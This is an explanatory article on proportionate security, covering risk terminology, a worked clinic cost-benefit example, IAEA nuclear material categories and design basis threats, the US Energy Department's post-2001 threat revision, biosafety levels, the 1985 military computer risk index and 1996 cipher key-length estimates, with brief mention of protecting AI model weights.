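# Matching security measures to the level of risk

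## What it means to match a control to a threat

Matching security measures to risk means deciding how much protection something needs, given what could happen to it and who might want to harm it. Weak protection makes loss more likely, but too much wastes money and obstructs work. A hospital that keeps its drugs behind three locked doors will stop thieves, but it may sometimes stop nurses from getting the drugs they need. By the 1970s, governments were writing guidance on this balance for their computer centres, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now face the same decision.

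A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

### The basic terms

An asset is anything someone wants to protect, such as a store of plutonium, a payroll file or a set of model weights. A threat is anything that could harm it. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts accidents, equipment failures and storms as threats, as well as attacks. People in nuclear security often use the word more narrowly. When a threat is a person or group, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s draft *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) uses "threat" for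 a hypothetical attacker that designers plan against and "adversary" for someone actually attempting an attack.

"Threat severity" covers both how much harm a threat could do and how capable and determined its source is. One can be high while the other is low, as when a flood does enormous harm with no attacker behind it.

A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. Controls can be technical (encryption), physical (a fence) or organisational (a rule that two people must approve a payment). NIST traces most vulnerabilities in information systems to controls that nobody applied or that still have some weakness.

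Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its size. Under NIST's manual, assessors estimate likelihood by combining the chance that an event begins with the chance that it then does damage. Separating the two is useful because many controls affect only one of them. A stronger lock, for example, may make a burglary less likely to succeed but no less likely to be attempted. The risk that remains after controls are in place is called residual risk, and someone has to decide to accept it.

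Many organisations sort their systems into risk tiers, each with a fixed set or strength of controls. The minimum set for a tier is its baseline, which the owner of a particular system may then adjust. This practice follows the principle of proportionality, which holds that protection should rise with risk and cost no more than the risk justifies. In nuclear security, this is called the graded approach. The IAEA glossary uses "proportionate" rather than "proportional" in its definition because "proportional" implies too precise a relationship. According to the glossary, nuclear security grades measures by the potential consequences of a malicious act, whereas nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, also grades them by likelihood. One plausible reason is that operators have long records of pump failures but very few records of attempted plutonium thefts.

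### Having a control and knowing that it works

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue from which US federal agencies pick their controls, separates functionality from assurance. Functionality is the set of protective features and procedures an organisation has in place. Assurance is the grounds for confidence that they are set up correctly, operate as intended and produce the result the organisation wanted. Evidence for assurance comes from tests, inspections and disciplined design, and producing it costs money in addition to the cost of the control.

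UnitedHealth Group required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, across the whole company, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). But one remote-access portal at its subsidiary Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments, did not have it. According to *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), given to the US Senate by UnitedHealth's chief executive, criminals entered through that portal with compromised credentials on February 12, 2024, then moved through the systems and copied data. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and loans to doctors and hospitals whose income had stopped. MPR News' *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication*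 (2024) reported that, at the time of the hearing, the company was still trying to find out why the server lacked the protection.

The control matched the threat in principle, but UnitedHealth had no reliable way of knowing whether each entry point had it. Even a well-reasoned choice of control can fail when an organization can't reliably check that it is in place.

### Three yardsticks for strength

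How strong should a control be? Practitioners answer with one of three yardsticks, or with some mixture of them.

One way to choose a control is by the harm that would follow if protection failed. The owner imagines the worst that could happen to the asset and protects it accordingly. This has the large practical advantage of requiring no knowledge of attackers. NIST treats the worst case as an upper bound on the risk from a single system, but warns that the bound can fail when several losses occur together or the same loss keeps recurring.

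A designer can also match controls to the attacker's capability, by describing an opponent and building protection that this opponent cannot beat. In nuclear security, the written description is called the design basis threat, and it sets out the attributes of the insiders and outsiders that a protection system has to handle. RAND's security levels for model weights follow the same logic. Attackers need a separate measure partly because, unlike floods, they react to controls. An attacker who meets a control may wait, pick an easier target, commit more resources or change method, which NIST calls threat shifting.

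By the last yardstick, a control is worth buying if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. Expected annual loss is the loss an event would cause multiplied by its probability in a year, or by its annual frequency if it happens more than once a year. If there are several threats, the assessor adds up the results. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, included a section on the idea in its *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974). Its *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) built a full procedure around it, adapting the work of Robert Courtney of IBM.

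American negligence law has a version of the same test, which Soo Hoo cites in *How Much Is Enough?*, an article on managing computer risk. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person who causes an injury is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is smaller than the probability of the injury (P) times its gravity (L), or B < PL. Economists later turned this comparison into models of optimal security spending.

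### A clinic and its three threats

Suppose a clinic keeps a database of 20,000 patients. The numbers that follow are invented.

A careless employee at a clinic sends a patient's file to the wrong address about ten times a year, at a cost of $2,000 each time. A criminal gang might break in, lock the database and demand a ransom. There is a one in two chance that a gang tries in any year, and one attempt in ten succeeds, so the clinic has a 5% chance each year of losing $2 million. A foreign intelligence service might also want the medical histories of a few patients who work in defence. The clinic puts the chance of that at 1 in 500 a year and the harm at $10 million.

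| Threat | Frequency or chance per year | Loss each time | Expected annual loss | Available control and its annual cost | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless employee | 10 times | $2,000 | $20,000 | Warning on outgoing mail, $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Criminal gang | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | Multi-factor authentication, $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Foreign intelligence service | 0.2% | $10,000,000 | $20,000 | Isolated network with constant monitoring, $400,000 | $0 at best |

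The clinic can choose controls by comparing what each one costs with how much it reduces expected loss. The mail warning costs $4,000 and saves $14,000 by catching seven mistakes in ten. Multi-factor authentication costs $30,000 and saves $80,000 by cutting the gang's success rate from one attempt in ten to one in fifty. The isolated network would cost $400,000 and save $20,000, so the clinic doesn't build it. The two controls it adopts cost $34,000 a year and reduce its expected loss from $140,000 to $46,000, which it accepts as residual risk.

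Ranking the threats by harm changes the order completely. The intelligence service could do five times as much damage as the gang and 5,000 times as much as one misdirected file. A clinic that protects its database according to the worst outcome therefore ends up considering the cost of the isolated network.

Attacker capability can guide the choice of controls only after the clinic has decided which attacker to defend against. Multi-factor authentication may be enough against the gang, but it is a small part of what the clinic would need against the intelligence service. The careless employee is not an attacker, so does not appear on this scale, and ranks last for harm per event. Yet the mail warning, which addresses employee carelessness, has the highest return in the table, saving $3.50 for every dollar spent.

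Expected loss has serious weaknesses, although it looks the most rigorous of the three answers. The employee and the intelligence service each have an expected loss of $20,000, but hardly anyone would find them equally worrying. Soo Hoo says the measure's main drawback is that one number cannot distinguish frequent small losses, which may be tolerable, from rare catastrophic ones.

The expected loss also depends on whose losses are counted. Most of the $10 million would fall on the patients and the state. If the clinic would bear only $200,000 of it, its own expected loss is $400 a year, and it has almost no financial reason to think about foreign spies. NIST's definition of impact includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, so an assessor who follows it would count the full $10 million, though the clinic's accountant might count only the clinic's share.

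The result also depends on the quality of the inputs. The National Bureau of Standards advised that estimates within a factor of ten were good enough in most cases, and gave users a grid with losses in powers of ten and frequencies in steps such as once in 3, 30 or 300 years. On that grid, the gang's attack (once in 20 years, $2 million) rounds to once in 30 years and $1 million. Expected loss drops from $100,000 to about $33,000, and multi-factor authentication saves only about $27,000, so it is no longer worth its $30,000 cost. The bureau did tell users to refine particular figures when choosing safeguards, and this example suggests that they should. Real data can also make safeguards look less worthwhile than they are. Soo Hoo ran a more elaborate model on publicly available figures and found that they justified only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak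 because many experts thought the figures understated computer crime.

Controls also overlap, so whether one is worth buying depends on which others are already in place. In the bureau's worked example, one safeguard costs $10,000 and saves $24,000, and another costs $17,000 and saves $25,000. Either would be worth buying alone, but a manager who already has the $17,000 safeguard gains only $6,000 more by adding the other, because the two mostly stop the same losses.

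Even so, neither harm nor attacker capability is a better measure. The clinic would spend without limit on an event that may never happen if it considered only harm, and would ignore the misdirected files if it considered only capability. NIST advises repeating the analysis from a second starting point, such as the assets if the first analysis began with the attackers, because the starting point can bias the result and leave some risks unidentified.

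### Why organisations use tiers

The clinic's analysis covered one database, three threats and three controls, but a government department may have thousands of systems. The 1979 guideline acknowledged that risk analysis is slow, that nobody can hurry it, and that it takes highly skilled people whom their own departments will miss. The bureau suggested that the team meet for only half of each day.

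According to NIST, experts who rely on their own experience can also rate the same risk very differently unless each rating is clearly defined. In the longer Stanford report behind his article, also titled *How Much Is Enough?*, Soo Hoo described the first generation of computer risk modelling as caught in endless "assessment, disagreement, and gridlock".

Tiers avoid much of the difficulty of estimating risk for each system. Someone assesses the risks and chooses the controls once for a whole class of systems, and each owner then only has to find the right class. Two similar clinics get similar protection. An auditor can check a system against a list of required controls, which is far easier than judging whether 1 in 500 was a sensible estimate of the chance of an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

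Grouping systems into tiers means that controls fit each system less closely. If a regulator puts all patient databases in one tier, a clinic with 20,000 patients gets the same baseline as a hospital group with two million, and the baseline probably suits one of them badly. Systems just above and just below a boundary get very different treatment for a trivial difference in risk. Adjusting the baseline locally can fix some of this, but each adjustment brings back a little of the analysis and disagreement that the tiers were meant to avoid. Tiers also go out of date. NIST notes that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, because threats and systems change. A tier table is in effect a risk assessment shared by many organisations, and they are reluctant to revise it.

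With or without tiers, matching a control to a threat depends on measuring the severity of the threat and the strength of the control. Severity is easier to measure for accidents than for attacks because past records help, and the clinic can count its misdirected files. For attackers, NIST has assessors judge intent, capability and targeting, and the clinic cannot count intelligence operations it never noticed.

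A control's strength is hard to establish for different reasons. The claim that multi-factor authentication cuts successful break-ins from one attempt in ten to one in fifty needs evidence from real attacks or realistic tests, and that evidence may go out of date because controls can lose effectiveness over time. Controls with the same name can also differ in strength, because the NIST catalogue leaves many details for each organisation to fill in. The catalogue warns that an organisation relying on somebody else's control cannot assume it is adequate just because the two controls share an identifier.

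## The first tier tables: nuclear material, dangerous microbes and classified computers

The earliest tier tables were mostly based on things an official could look up, such as the weight of a piece of plutonium or the security clearance in a user's file, rather than on measurements of attackers. Nuclear security then added a written description of the attacker. Governments have had trouble keeping that description current, which shows why others preferred to leave attackers out.

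### Nuclear material by type and weight

The IAEA published its first recommendations on guarding nuclear material in March 1972, according to Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*. A revised version was issued in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, the name specialists still use, and the agency has revised it five more times, most recently in 2011. The recommendations do not bind states by themselves. But some bilateral agreements make them binding for material one country supplies to another, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*.

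At their centre is a table that sorts material by what a thief could do with it. A competent group could build a bomb from stolen plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These are the thresholds in the 1989 revision, the IAEA's *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
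|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | 1 kg or less |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | – | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |

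Used reactor fuel can drop one security category while it gives off more than 100 rads an hour at one metre, enough to soon make an unshielded thief ill.

The category then determines the protection. Operators keep Category I material in an "inner area" within a fenced "protected area", which is itself inside a limited-access zone. Only people vetted for trustworthiness, and those they escort, may enter the inner area. Category II material should be kept at least in the protected area. One site can hold several categories, so a building with a few hundred grams of plutonium need not have the same defences as a neighbouring vault that holds Category I material.

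The table is the graded approach in its simplest form, and an inspector can apply it with a scale and a laboratory result. However, it grades only the risk of theft and doesn't cover sabotage, a limitation the IAEA acknowledged in 1989. Fuel for most power reactors has low enrichment and so ranks low in the table, yet wrecking the reactor could release radioactivity over a wide area. The agency told states to assess the risk of sabotage separately for each plant, whatever the category of the material inside.

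The table is also poorly suited to high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel enriched to between 5% and 20% that developers of advanced reactors want. At 19% enrichment, ten kilograms and ten tonnes are both Category II, and no quantity reaches Category I. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, asks the IAEA to study how attractive this fuel would be to thieves at different enrichments, forms and quantities, and to revise the categories accordingly.

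### Writing down the attacker

Categories determine which material needs the most protection, but how many guards a vault needs and how thick its door should be depend on who might target it. The nuclear industry uses the design basis threat to make those decisions.

The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how a government should write a design basis threat. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces, customs and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers, including their numbers, weapons, money, skills, willingness to die and chances of getting inside help. A government-appointed authority then screens out attackers who could not or would not cause unacceptable harm, groups the rest into types, adjusts the types for policy reasons, fits them to particular sites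 and settles the final text. Site operators comment throughout, especially on what defending against a given threat would cost them.

The IAEA advises officials screening the list of possible attackers not to drop one merely because today's defences would stop that attacker, since an operator might later remove defences that the written threat no longer justifies. It also advises them to describe an attacker using only features that a single real group could plausibly combine, rather than the worst feature of every group on the list.

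At the policy step, caution and uncertainty lead to a design basis threat that describes a more capable attacker, while cost-benefit considerations may lead to a less capable one. The IAEA accepts both as legitimate. The government also sets a threat level above which it takes primary responsibility, because an operator may lack the means to fight the strongest attackers. The design basis threat therefore combines a forecast of attackers with a decision about who pays for protection against them.

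The finished document can be short. The IAEA's model is a form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. Officials fill in the number of attackers, their funding (low or high), their weapons, explosives and tools, whether they would kill, and whether an insider would help them actively or passively. Governments keep the completed form secret.

The IAEA recommends a design basis threat for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. The regulator gives this description of potential attackers to the operator, who must design a security system and show that it would defeat them. For less dangerous material, the regulator can write a looser "representative threat statement", keep it to itself and give operators a list of required measures. The list is easier to follow, and compliance is easier to inspect. A design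 basis threat requires more expertise from both regulator and operator, but the IAEA thinks it can give greater assurance that the protection is enough.

An operator uses the document to write attack scenarios, each with a route, the chance of detection at each point and the time each barrier would take to breach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm sounds at the fence, the doors beyond it hold for nine minutes and the guards arrive in six, which is soon enough. Even if nothing at the site changes, officials may later add better explosives to the written threat. If the doors would then hold for only four minutes, the guards would arrive two minutes late.

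Paper scenarios depend on guesses about how people behave under fire, so operators also stage attacks. *Requirements for a State's Physical Protection Regime* (2011), a training workbook from Sandia National Laboratories, defines a force-on-force exercise as one in which trained staff play the attackers within the limits of the design basis threat. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, combines these exercises with computer simulations and advice from specialists such as US Special Forces. The exercises give assurance that an inventory of fences and cameras cannot. But they test the guards only against the attackers described in the design basis threat, so if that document is out of date, a site can pass and still be vulnerable.

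### How the United States rewrote its threat after 2001

On September 11, 2001, DOE's sites were working to a design basis threat from 1999. Officials realised at once that it was obsolete, because the attacks pointed to larger groups, larger vehicle bombs and an intention to kill as many people as possible. DOE issued the replacement 21 months later, in May 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2004), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, explains the delay.

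DOE traditionally based the threat it planned for on the Postulated Threat, an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The agencies planned to finish a new one by April 2002 but didn't release it until January 2003. They were late because they had other work after the attacks and argued sharply over how large a terrorist group to assume and what it would cost to defend against one. DOE wrote four drafts of its own policy. Its procedures typically allowed 60 days for comments on a proposed policy and 60 more to settle disagreements. DOE officials also argued over the size of the group and the cost, and some called the result the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat DOE could afford to defend against.

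Sites posted more guards before the document was issued. Within hours of the attacks, they moved from the alert level for a low terrorist threat to the level for a high one, which added nearly 30 measures, such as more vehicle inspections and more heavily armed patrols. The higher alert levels cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly on overtime. DOE's inspector general found that guards were tired, trained less and took part in fewer force-on-force exercises. This left DOE less able to find out whether the added visible protection worked. Most sites had not tested the new measures with simulations or full exercises, so GAO concluded that their effect on a larger, well-armed group was largely unknown.

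In a second emergency order in October 2001, the Secretary of Energy told sites to plan defences that would keep attackers from ever reaching certain materials. Some sites estimated the cost at $30 million to $200 million each, others were unsure what the order meant, and the sites never fully carried it out.

The threat that DOE adopted in 2003 assumed more attackers than the old one, but in most cases fewer than the intelligence agencies had estimated. Sites that handled complete nuclear weapons had to prepare for a force near the bottom of the agencies' range. Other sites with Category I material had to prepare for a smaller force, about the size that DOE had assumed in the early 1980s. DOE called this a graded threat. Its security office argued that a finished weapon was a more attractive target, that terrorists would find it harder to operate inside the United States than abroad, and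 that the agencies had looked ten years ahead while DOE needed to look only five.

The department's own oversight office objected because intruders at some of the sites in the lower group might be able to assemble a crude bomb on the spot from the material they found there. The worst outcome would then be a nuclear explosion, just as at a weapons site. Some DOE officials and one at the Department of Defense rejected the whole idea of changing the number of terrorists to suit the target. They had a point, because the graded approach means giving more dangerous assets stronger defences, which can be done without predicting what terrorists will do. DOE was also predicting that fewer terrorists would come for a less dangerous asset, and GAO reported that DOE's support for this was the opinion of its own experts.

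DOE gave its sites until the end of fiscal year 2006 to upgrade their defences against the new threat, but some estimated that they could need five years even with enough money. The department had no official estimate of the total cost in 2004, and its first dedicated request was $134 million for fiscal year 2005. GAO judged that, until the upgrades were ready, some sites were probably at higher risk under the new threat than they had been under the old one. The risk was higher because DOE had revised its estimate of the attackers, not because the defences had weakened.

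They may not have caught up before the next revision. DOE changed the threat substantially again in 2004, 2005 and 2007, according to a GAO briefing quoted by POGO, an American watchdog group. POGO reported that the department had fallen behind on the 2005 version and that upgrades could cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions.

### The international guidance under revision

The IAEA's guide suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, but DOE needed longer than that to write one in an emergency. For sudden changes in the threat, the IAEA recommends a shortcut in which the government agrees in advance on a few elevated threat levels and the extra measures operators must take at each. DOE's alert levels worked this way, and its experience suggests testing such measures in exercises before they are needed.

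The IAEA recommendations that sit above that guide are out of date in places. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) is the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, and by February 2026 the agency had begun to replace it, with priorities that include insiders, computer security and emerging threats. NTI lists events that the 2011 text hardly anticipated, including an unidentified insider's sabotage of the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium in 2014, a cyberattack on the Kudankulam plant in India in 2019, and attempted drone attacks on nuclear sites in several countries.

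NTI wants states to analyse threats continuously, share their findings with operators and check how operators respond. It also proposes a minimum threat that every nuclear power plant and every store of Category I material should be able to withstand: a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders operating as more than one team, cooperation between the two, and cyber and drone attacks. A common minimum would make it harder for a government to list only the attackers it can afford to defend against. It is less clear that continuous analysis would prevent delays, because DOE officials knew within days that the threat they had defined was obsolete, but then took longer to agree on a new one and pay for the defences against it.

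### Microbes and the work that people do with them

DOE's 2003 design basis threat was the first to cover biological sabotage, and for this the department relied on laboratory safety standards from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). GAO objected that these were not physical security standards. They were written to stop microbes from infecting staff or escaping by accident, so a laboratory that meets them may still do little to stop a thief who has a key.

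The standards arrange laboratories in four biosafety levels, which Anthropic later drew on for its AI Safety Levels. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory with a sink and hygiene rules, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 2, staff restrict access and use a ventilated cabinet for procedures that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease if inhaled. It adds two consecutive self-closing doors and air that always flows inwards, and staff handle live microbes only in cabinets or other enclosures. Level 4 is for deadly agents that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus. Workers either wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into a gas-tight cabinet.

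A separate scale sorts the organisms into four risk groups by how ill they make people, how easily they spread and whether treatment exists. For many organisms the risk group number matches the level, but the level also depends on the work being done. HIV belongs to risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories test patients' blood for it at level 2, because the virus does not spread through the air and a blood sample contains little of it. Staff who grow it in large, concentrated volumes need level 3. American guidelines put anthrax bacteria in risk group 2, but producing them in quantity, or doing anything likely to throw spores into the air, requires level 3.

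The organism determines the starting level, and a local assessment of the procedure, quantity and staff determines the final one. Nuclear categories also take quantity into account, but not what the operator is doing with the material. The drawback of the biological approach is that two competent safety committees can assign different levels to the same work.

### The 1985 risk index for military computers

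By the early 1980s the US military wanted to let people with different clearances share one computer. The danger was that a user cleared for little would reach secrets meant for someone else, perhaps with the help of hostile code hidden in a program. In 1983 the Department of Defense's Computer Security Center published a rating system for computers, which everyone called the Orange Book after its cover. It ranked systems from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 up to A1. It left open which class a given system needed, and the DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) filled the gap with a subtraction:

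Risk index = Rmax − Rmin

Rmax is the rating of the most sensitive data on the system, and Rmin is the rating of the least-cleared user's clearance. Some data also belong to "categories", which are open only to people with special authorisation as well as clearance.

| Rating | Least-cleared user (Rmin) | Most sensitive data (Rmax) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No clearance | Unclassified |
| 1 | No clearance, but authorised to see sensitive unclassified data | Sensitive unclassified |
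| 2 | Confidential | Confidential, or sensitive unclassified with categories |
| 3 | Secret | Secret, or Confidential with categories |
| 4 | Top Secret, after a background investigation | Secret with categories, at most one of which holds Secret data |
| 5 | Top Secret, after a special background investigation | Top Secret, or Secret with two or more categories of Secret data |
| 6 | Authorised for one category | Top Secret with categories, at most one of which holds Secret or Top Secret data |
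| 7 | Authorised for several categories | Top Secret with two or more categories of Secret or Top Secret data |

The rating for data without categories jumps from 3 for Secret to 5 for Top Secret. The centre explained that losing Secret data does "serious" damage to national security, while losing Top Secret data does "exceptionally grave" damage.

If the least-cleared user's rating is at least as high as the data's, the index is 0, or 1 if the system holds a category that some users are not allowed to see. Top Secret clearances come in two grades but Top Secret data in only one, so a system with Top Secret data and a user with the lower grade would score 5 − 4 = 1. The centre made this case the formula's one exception and set the index to 0.

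The index then gives the minimum class, which also depends on whether the system's environment is "closed" or "open". In a closed environment, the people who write the applications hold sufficient clearances, and strict control over changes keeps hostile code out. All other environments are open, and most systems ran in open ones.

| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
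|---|---|---|
| 0 | C2 | C2 |
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 | * | * (A1 in the companion volume) |
| 6 | * | * |
| 7 | * | * |

At index 0, a system without sensitive data needs only C1. A system has no prescribed minimum if every user has the clearance and the need to know for everything on it.

If every user of a system has at least a Secret clearance and the most sensitive data are Top Secret without categories, the index is 5 − 3 = 2, and the system must be B2 or better. B1 systems label their data and enforce rules based on the labels. A B2 system does this too, but its builders also work from a formal model of the security rules, organise the security code so that others can test and review it thoroughly, and deal with covert channels, the indirect routes by which hostile code could leak data. A1, the highest class, has no security features that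 B3 lacks. It mainly adds formal analysis showing that the builders implemented the design correctly. In the NIST catalogue's terms, A1 offers the same functionality as B3 with more assurance.

Anyone who receives unreviewed output counts as a user. Suppose a system in an open environment holds Secret data and its least-cleared user has a Confidential clearance. The index is 1, so B1 is enough. If someone passes an unclassified report printed by the system to a person without a clearance before a responsible official has reviewed it, that person becomes an indirect user. The index rises to 3, and the system should have been B3.

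The asterisks mark combinations that the centre considered "beyond the state of current computer security technology". A computer that holds Top Secret data and is open to people without any clearance has an index of 5, and in an open environment no class was good enough for that. The centre told managers to add physical, personnel or administrative measures instead, such as processing data of different sensitivity at different times or admitting fewer people. If every user first obtained a Secret clearance, the index would fall from 5 to 2 and a B2 system would suffice. The two official documents carry the same date but differ on index 5 in a closed environment. The requirements have an asterisk there, but the companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), has A1 and explains that careful control of applications makes such a system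 possible.

In that companion volume, the DoD Computer Security Center acknowledged that risk also depends on the importance of the mission, the need to keep a service running, and threat severity. It left all three out of the calculation because the index alone "can be uniformly applied". Rmax already represents the harm a leak would do, so the index mainly lacks the other half of severity, the capability and determination of whoever wants the data. A payroll office and an embassy next to a hostile intelligence service get the same index if their clearances and data match. Managers could choose a higher class where they saw additional risks, such as a lot of top-level data or many users with the lowest clearance, but the centre gave them no scale for doing so.

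Subtraction gives similar systems similar protection, as tiers usually do, but it also gives some unlike cases the same score. Users without a clearance on a system with Secret data score 3, and so do users with a Confidential clearance on a system with Top Secret data. The centre made an exception for at least one such case. People who may see only sensitive unclassified data score 1 on a system with Confidential data, which would normally require B1, but a footnote requires B2 because they have no real clearance.

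### The Navy researchers' alternative

In *An Approach to Determining Computer Security Requirements for Navy Systems* (1985), Carl Landwehr of the Naval Research Laboratory and H. O. Lubbes of the Naval Electronic Systems Command criticised the index, then still a draft, as too simple for the Navy's systems. They also criticised the Navy's existing instruction, which had managers estimate a system's expected annual loss in dollars but gave developers no specific technical requirements. The centre thanks Lubbes among the reviewers of both its documents.

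Their main complaint was that the index ignores what users can do. Someone who can only read a screen has far fewer ways to attack a computer than someone who can write programs on it, yet with equal clearances they produce the same index. Landwehr and Lubbes, in *Determining Security Requirements for Complex Systems with the Orange Book*, a conference version of the work, therefore rate three further factors from 1 to 3:

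- the user's equipment, from a receive-only terminal to a personal computer;
- the connection, from a one-way message link to a live network;
- what the main computer lets the user do, from receiving output to full programming.

The "system risk" is the sum of these ratings, with minor exceptions, and runs from 3 to 9. The researchers also adopted the difference between data and clearance from the draft, calling it "data exposure". A table combines the two to give an Orange Book class.

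The worked example is a system that tracks ships and holds Top Secret data in several categories (rating 7). Its analysts are cleared for all of the data, so their data exposure is 0. They use simple interactive terminals (2), connect directly (3) and submit transactions (2), which gives a system risk of 7, and the table requires class C2. Its subscribers only receive reports, on receive-only terminals over a one-way link, so their system risk is the minimum of 3. But some subscribers have only a Secret clearance (rating 3), so their data exposure is 7 − 3 = 4, for which the table requires B2. The whole system therefore needs B2, because the riskiest group of users determines the class. Under the official index, the same system scores 4 and needs A1 in an open environment, two classes higher.

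If the subscribers then get personal computers, that alone raises their system risk from 3 to 5, and the main computer has to be B3. If they also get a live network connection and permission to submit transactions, the risk reaches 8 and the requirement becomes A1. The official index stays at 4 throughout because nobody's clearance has changed and the data are the same. The Navy method shows what security the new terminals would require before anyone buys them. A manager who can get only a B1 computer can also use the method to find functions to restrict until B1 is enough.

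Landwehr and Lubbes addressed the objection that their method sometimes permits weaker systems than the official one. They replied that the official index can't distinguish readers from programmers, so it has to be set for the worst case. This answer is persuasive but partial. They also conceded that nobody can quantify risk precisely and that some systems would fall near the boundaries, but they thought a coarse scheme was better than ignoring factors that everyone knew mattered.

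The numbers rest on judgment. The scheme's designers assumed that each step on each scale adds roughly the same amount of risk, and they filled in the final table by working through examples and consulting the draft guidance and existing directives. They did not check it against records of real break-ins, and the official documents cite no such records. The scheme also deals more with what a user could do than with who would want to try. Like the index it was meant to improve, it leaves out an attacker's skill and resources.

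## Controls sized to the attacker, 1996 to 2013

Cryptographers had an easier problem than the designers of the 1985 schemes for military computers. An attacker can always try to read an encrypted message by testing every possible key, at a cost that depends largely on the price of computer chips. Over the next two decades, specialists tried to describe other kinds of attack as precisely, but had less success.

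### Key lengths and attackers' budgets

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) worked out how long a symmetric cipher's key must be to withstand attackers with different budgets. Symmetric ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and an attacker has to try half of them on average. US export rules at the time generally limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. The government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), probably the most widely used cipher, had 56-bit keys.

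According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, hired the seven authors to make the estimate. Software companies had an interest in looser export limits, but the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to check. These are the times for the fastest tool on each budget, at late-1995 prices:

| Attacker | Budget | Tool | Average time to find a 40-bit key | Average time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in 1995 |
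|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Almost nothing | Spare time on existing computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
| Casual hacker | $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 18 months | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
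| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

A 75-bit key is 19 bits longer than a DES key, so finding it takes 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) times as long. The intelligence agency would need about 70 days instead of 12 seconds, and the big company would need six years instead of six minutes. The agency would recover five keys a year, at about $19 million each.

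Some secrets must be kept for decades, and many ciphers stay in use that long, so the paper added an allowance for faster computers. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, it doubles about 13.3 times in 20 years (240 months ÷ 18). Each doubling cancels the benefit of one bit, so a key needs about 14 more bits to be as safe at the end of the period as at the start. Adding 14 to the initial 75 bits gives 89, and the paper recommended at least 90.

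Key strength can be matched to its threat more closely than any other control in this history, because key strength and the attacker's effort are both measured in keys tried, and people could forecast how fast the attacker's capacity would grow. A designer could name the attackers a key would stop and estimate for how long, which nobody could do for a fence or an Orange Book class.

Proportionality matters most where extra strength is expensive, so it hardly matters for encryption. Blaze and colleagues saw little reason to fit the strength of encryption to the sensitivity of the data, because encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. They advised designers to give everything the strength that the most sensitive message needs. The clinic with three threats could not afford to do this.

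Someone still has to choose the attacker. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* avoids attacker budgets because an organisation can rarely identify its attackers and has even more trouble judging their power. It starts by assuming that DES, with its 56-bit key, was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. If the 18-month doubling is the only adjustment, the 14 years to 1996 add about nine bits, for a total of 65. That falls between the corporate department and the big company in the 1996 table, and is ten bits below the length recommended there against an intelligence agency.

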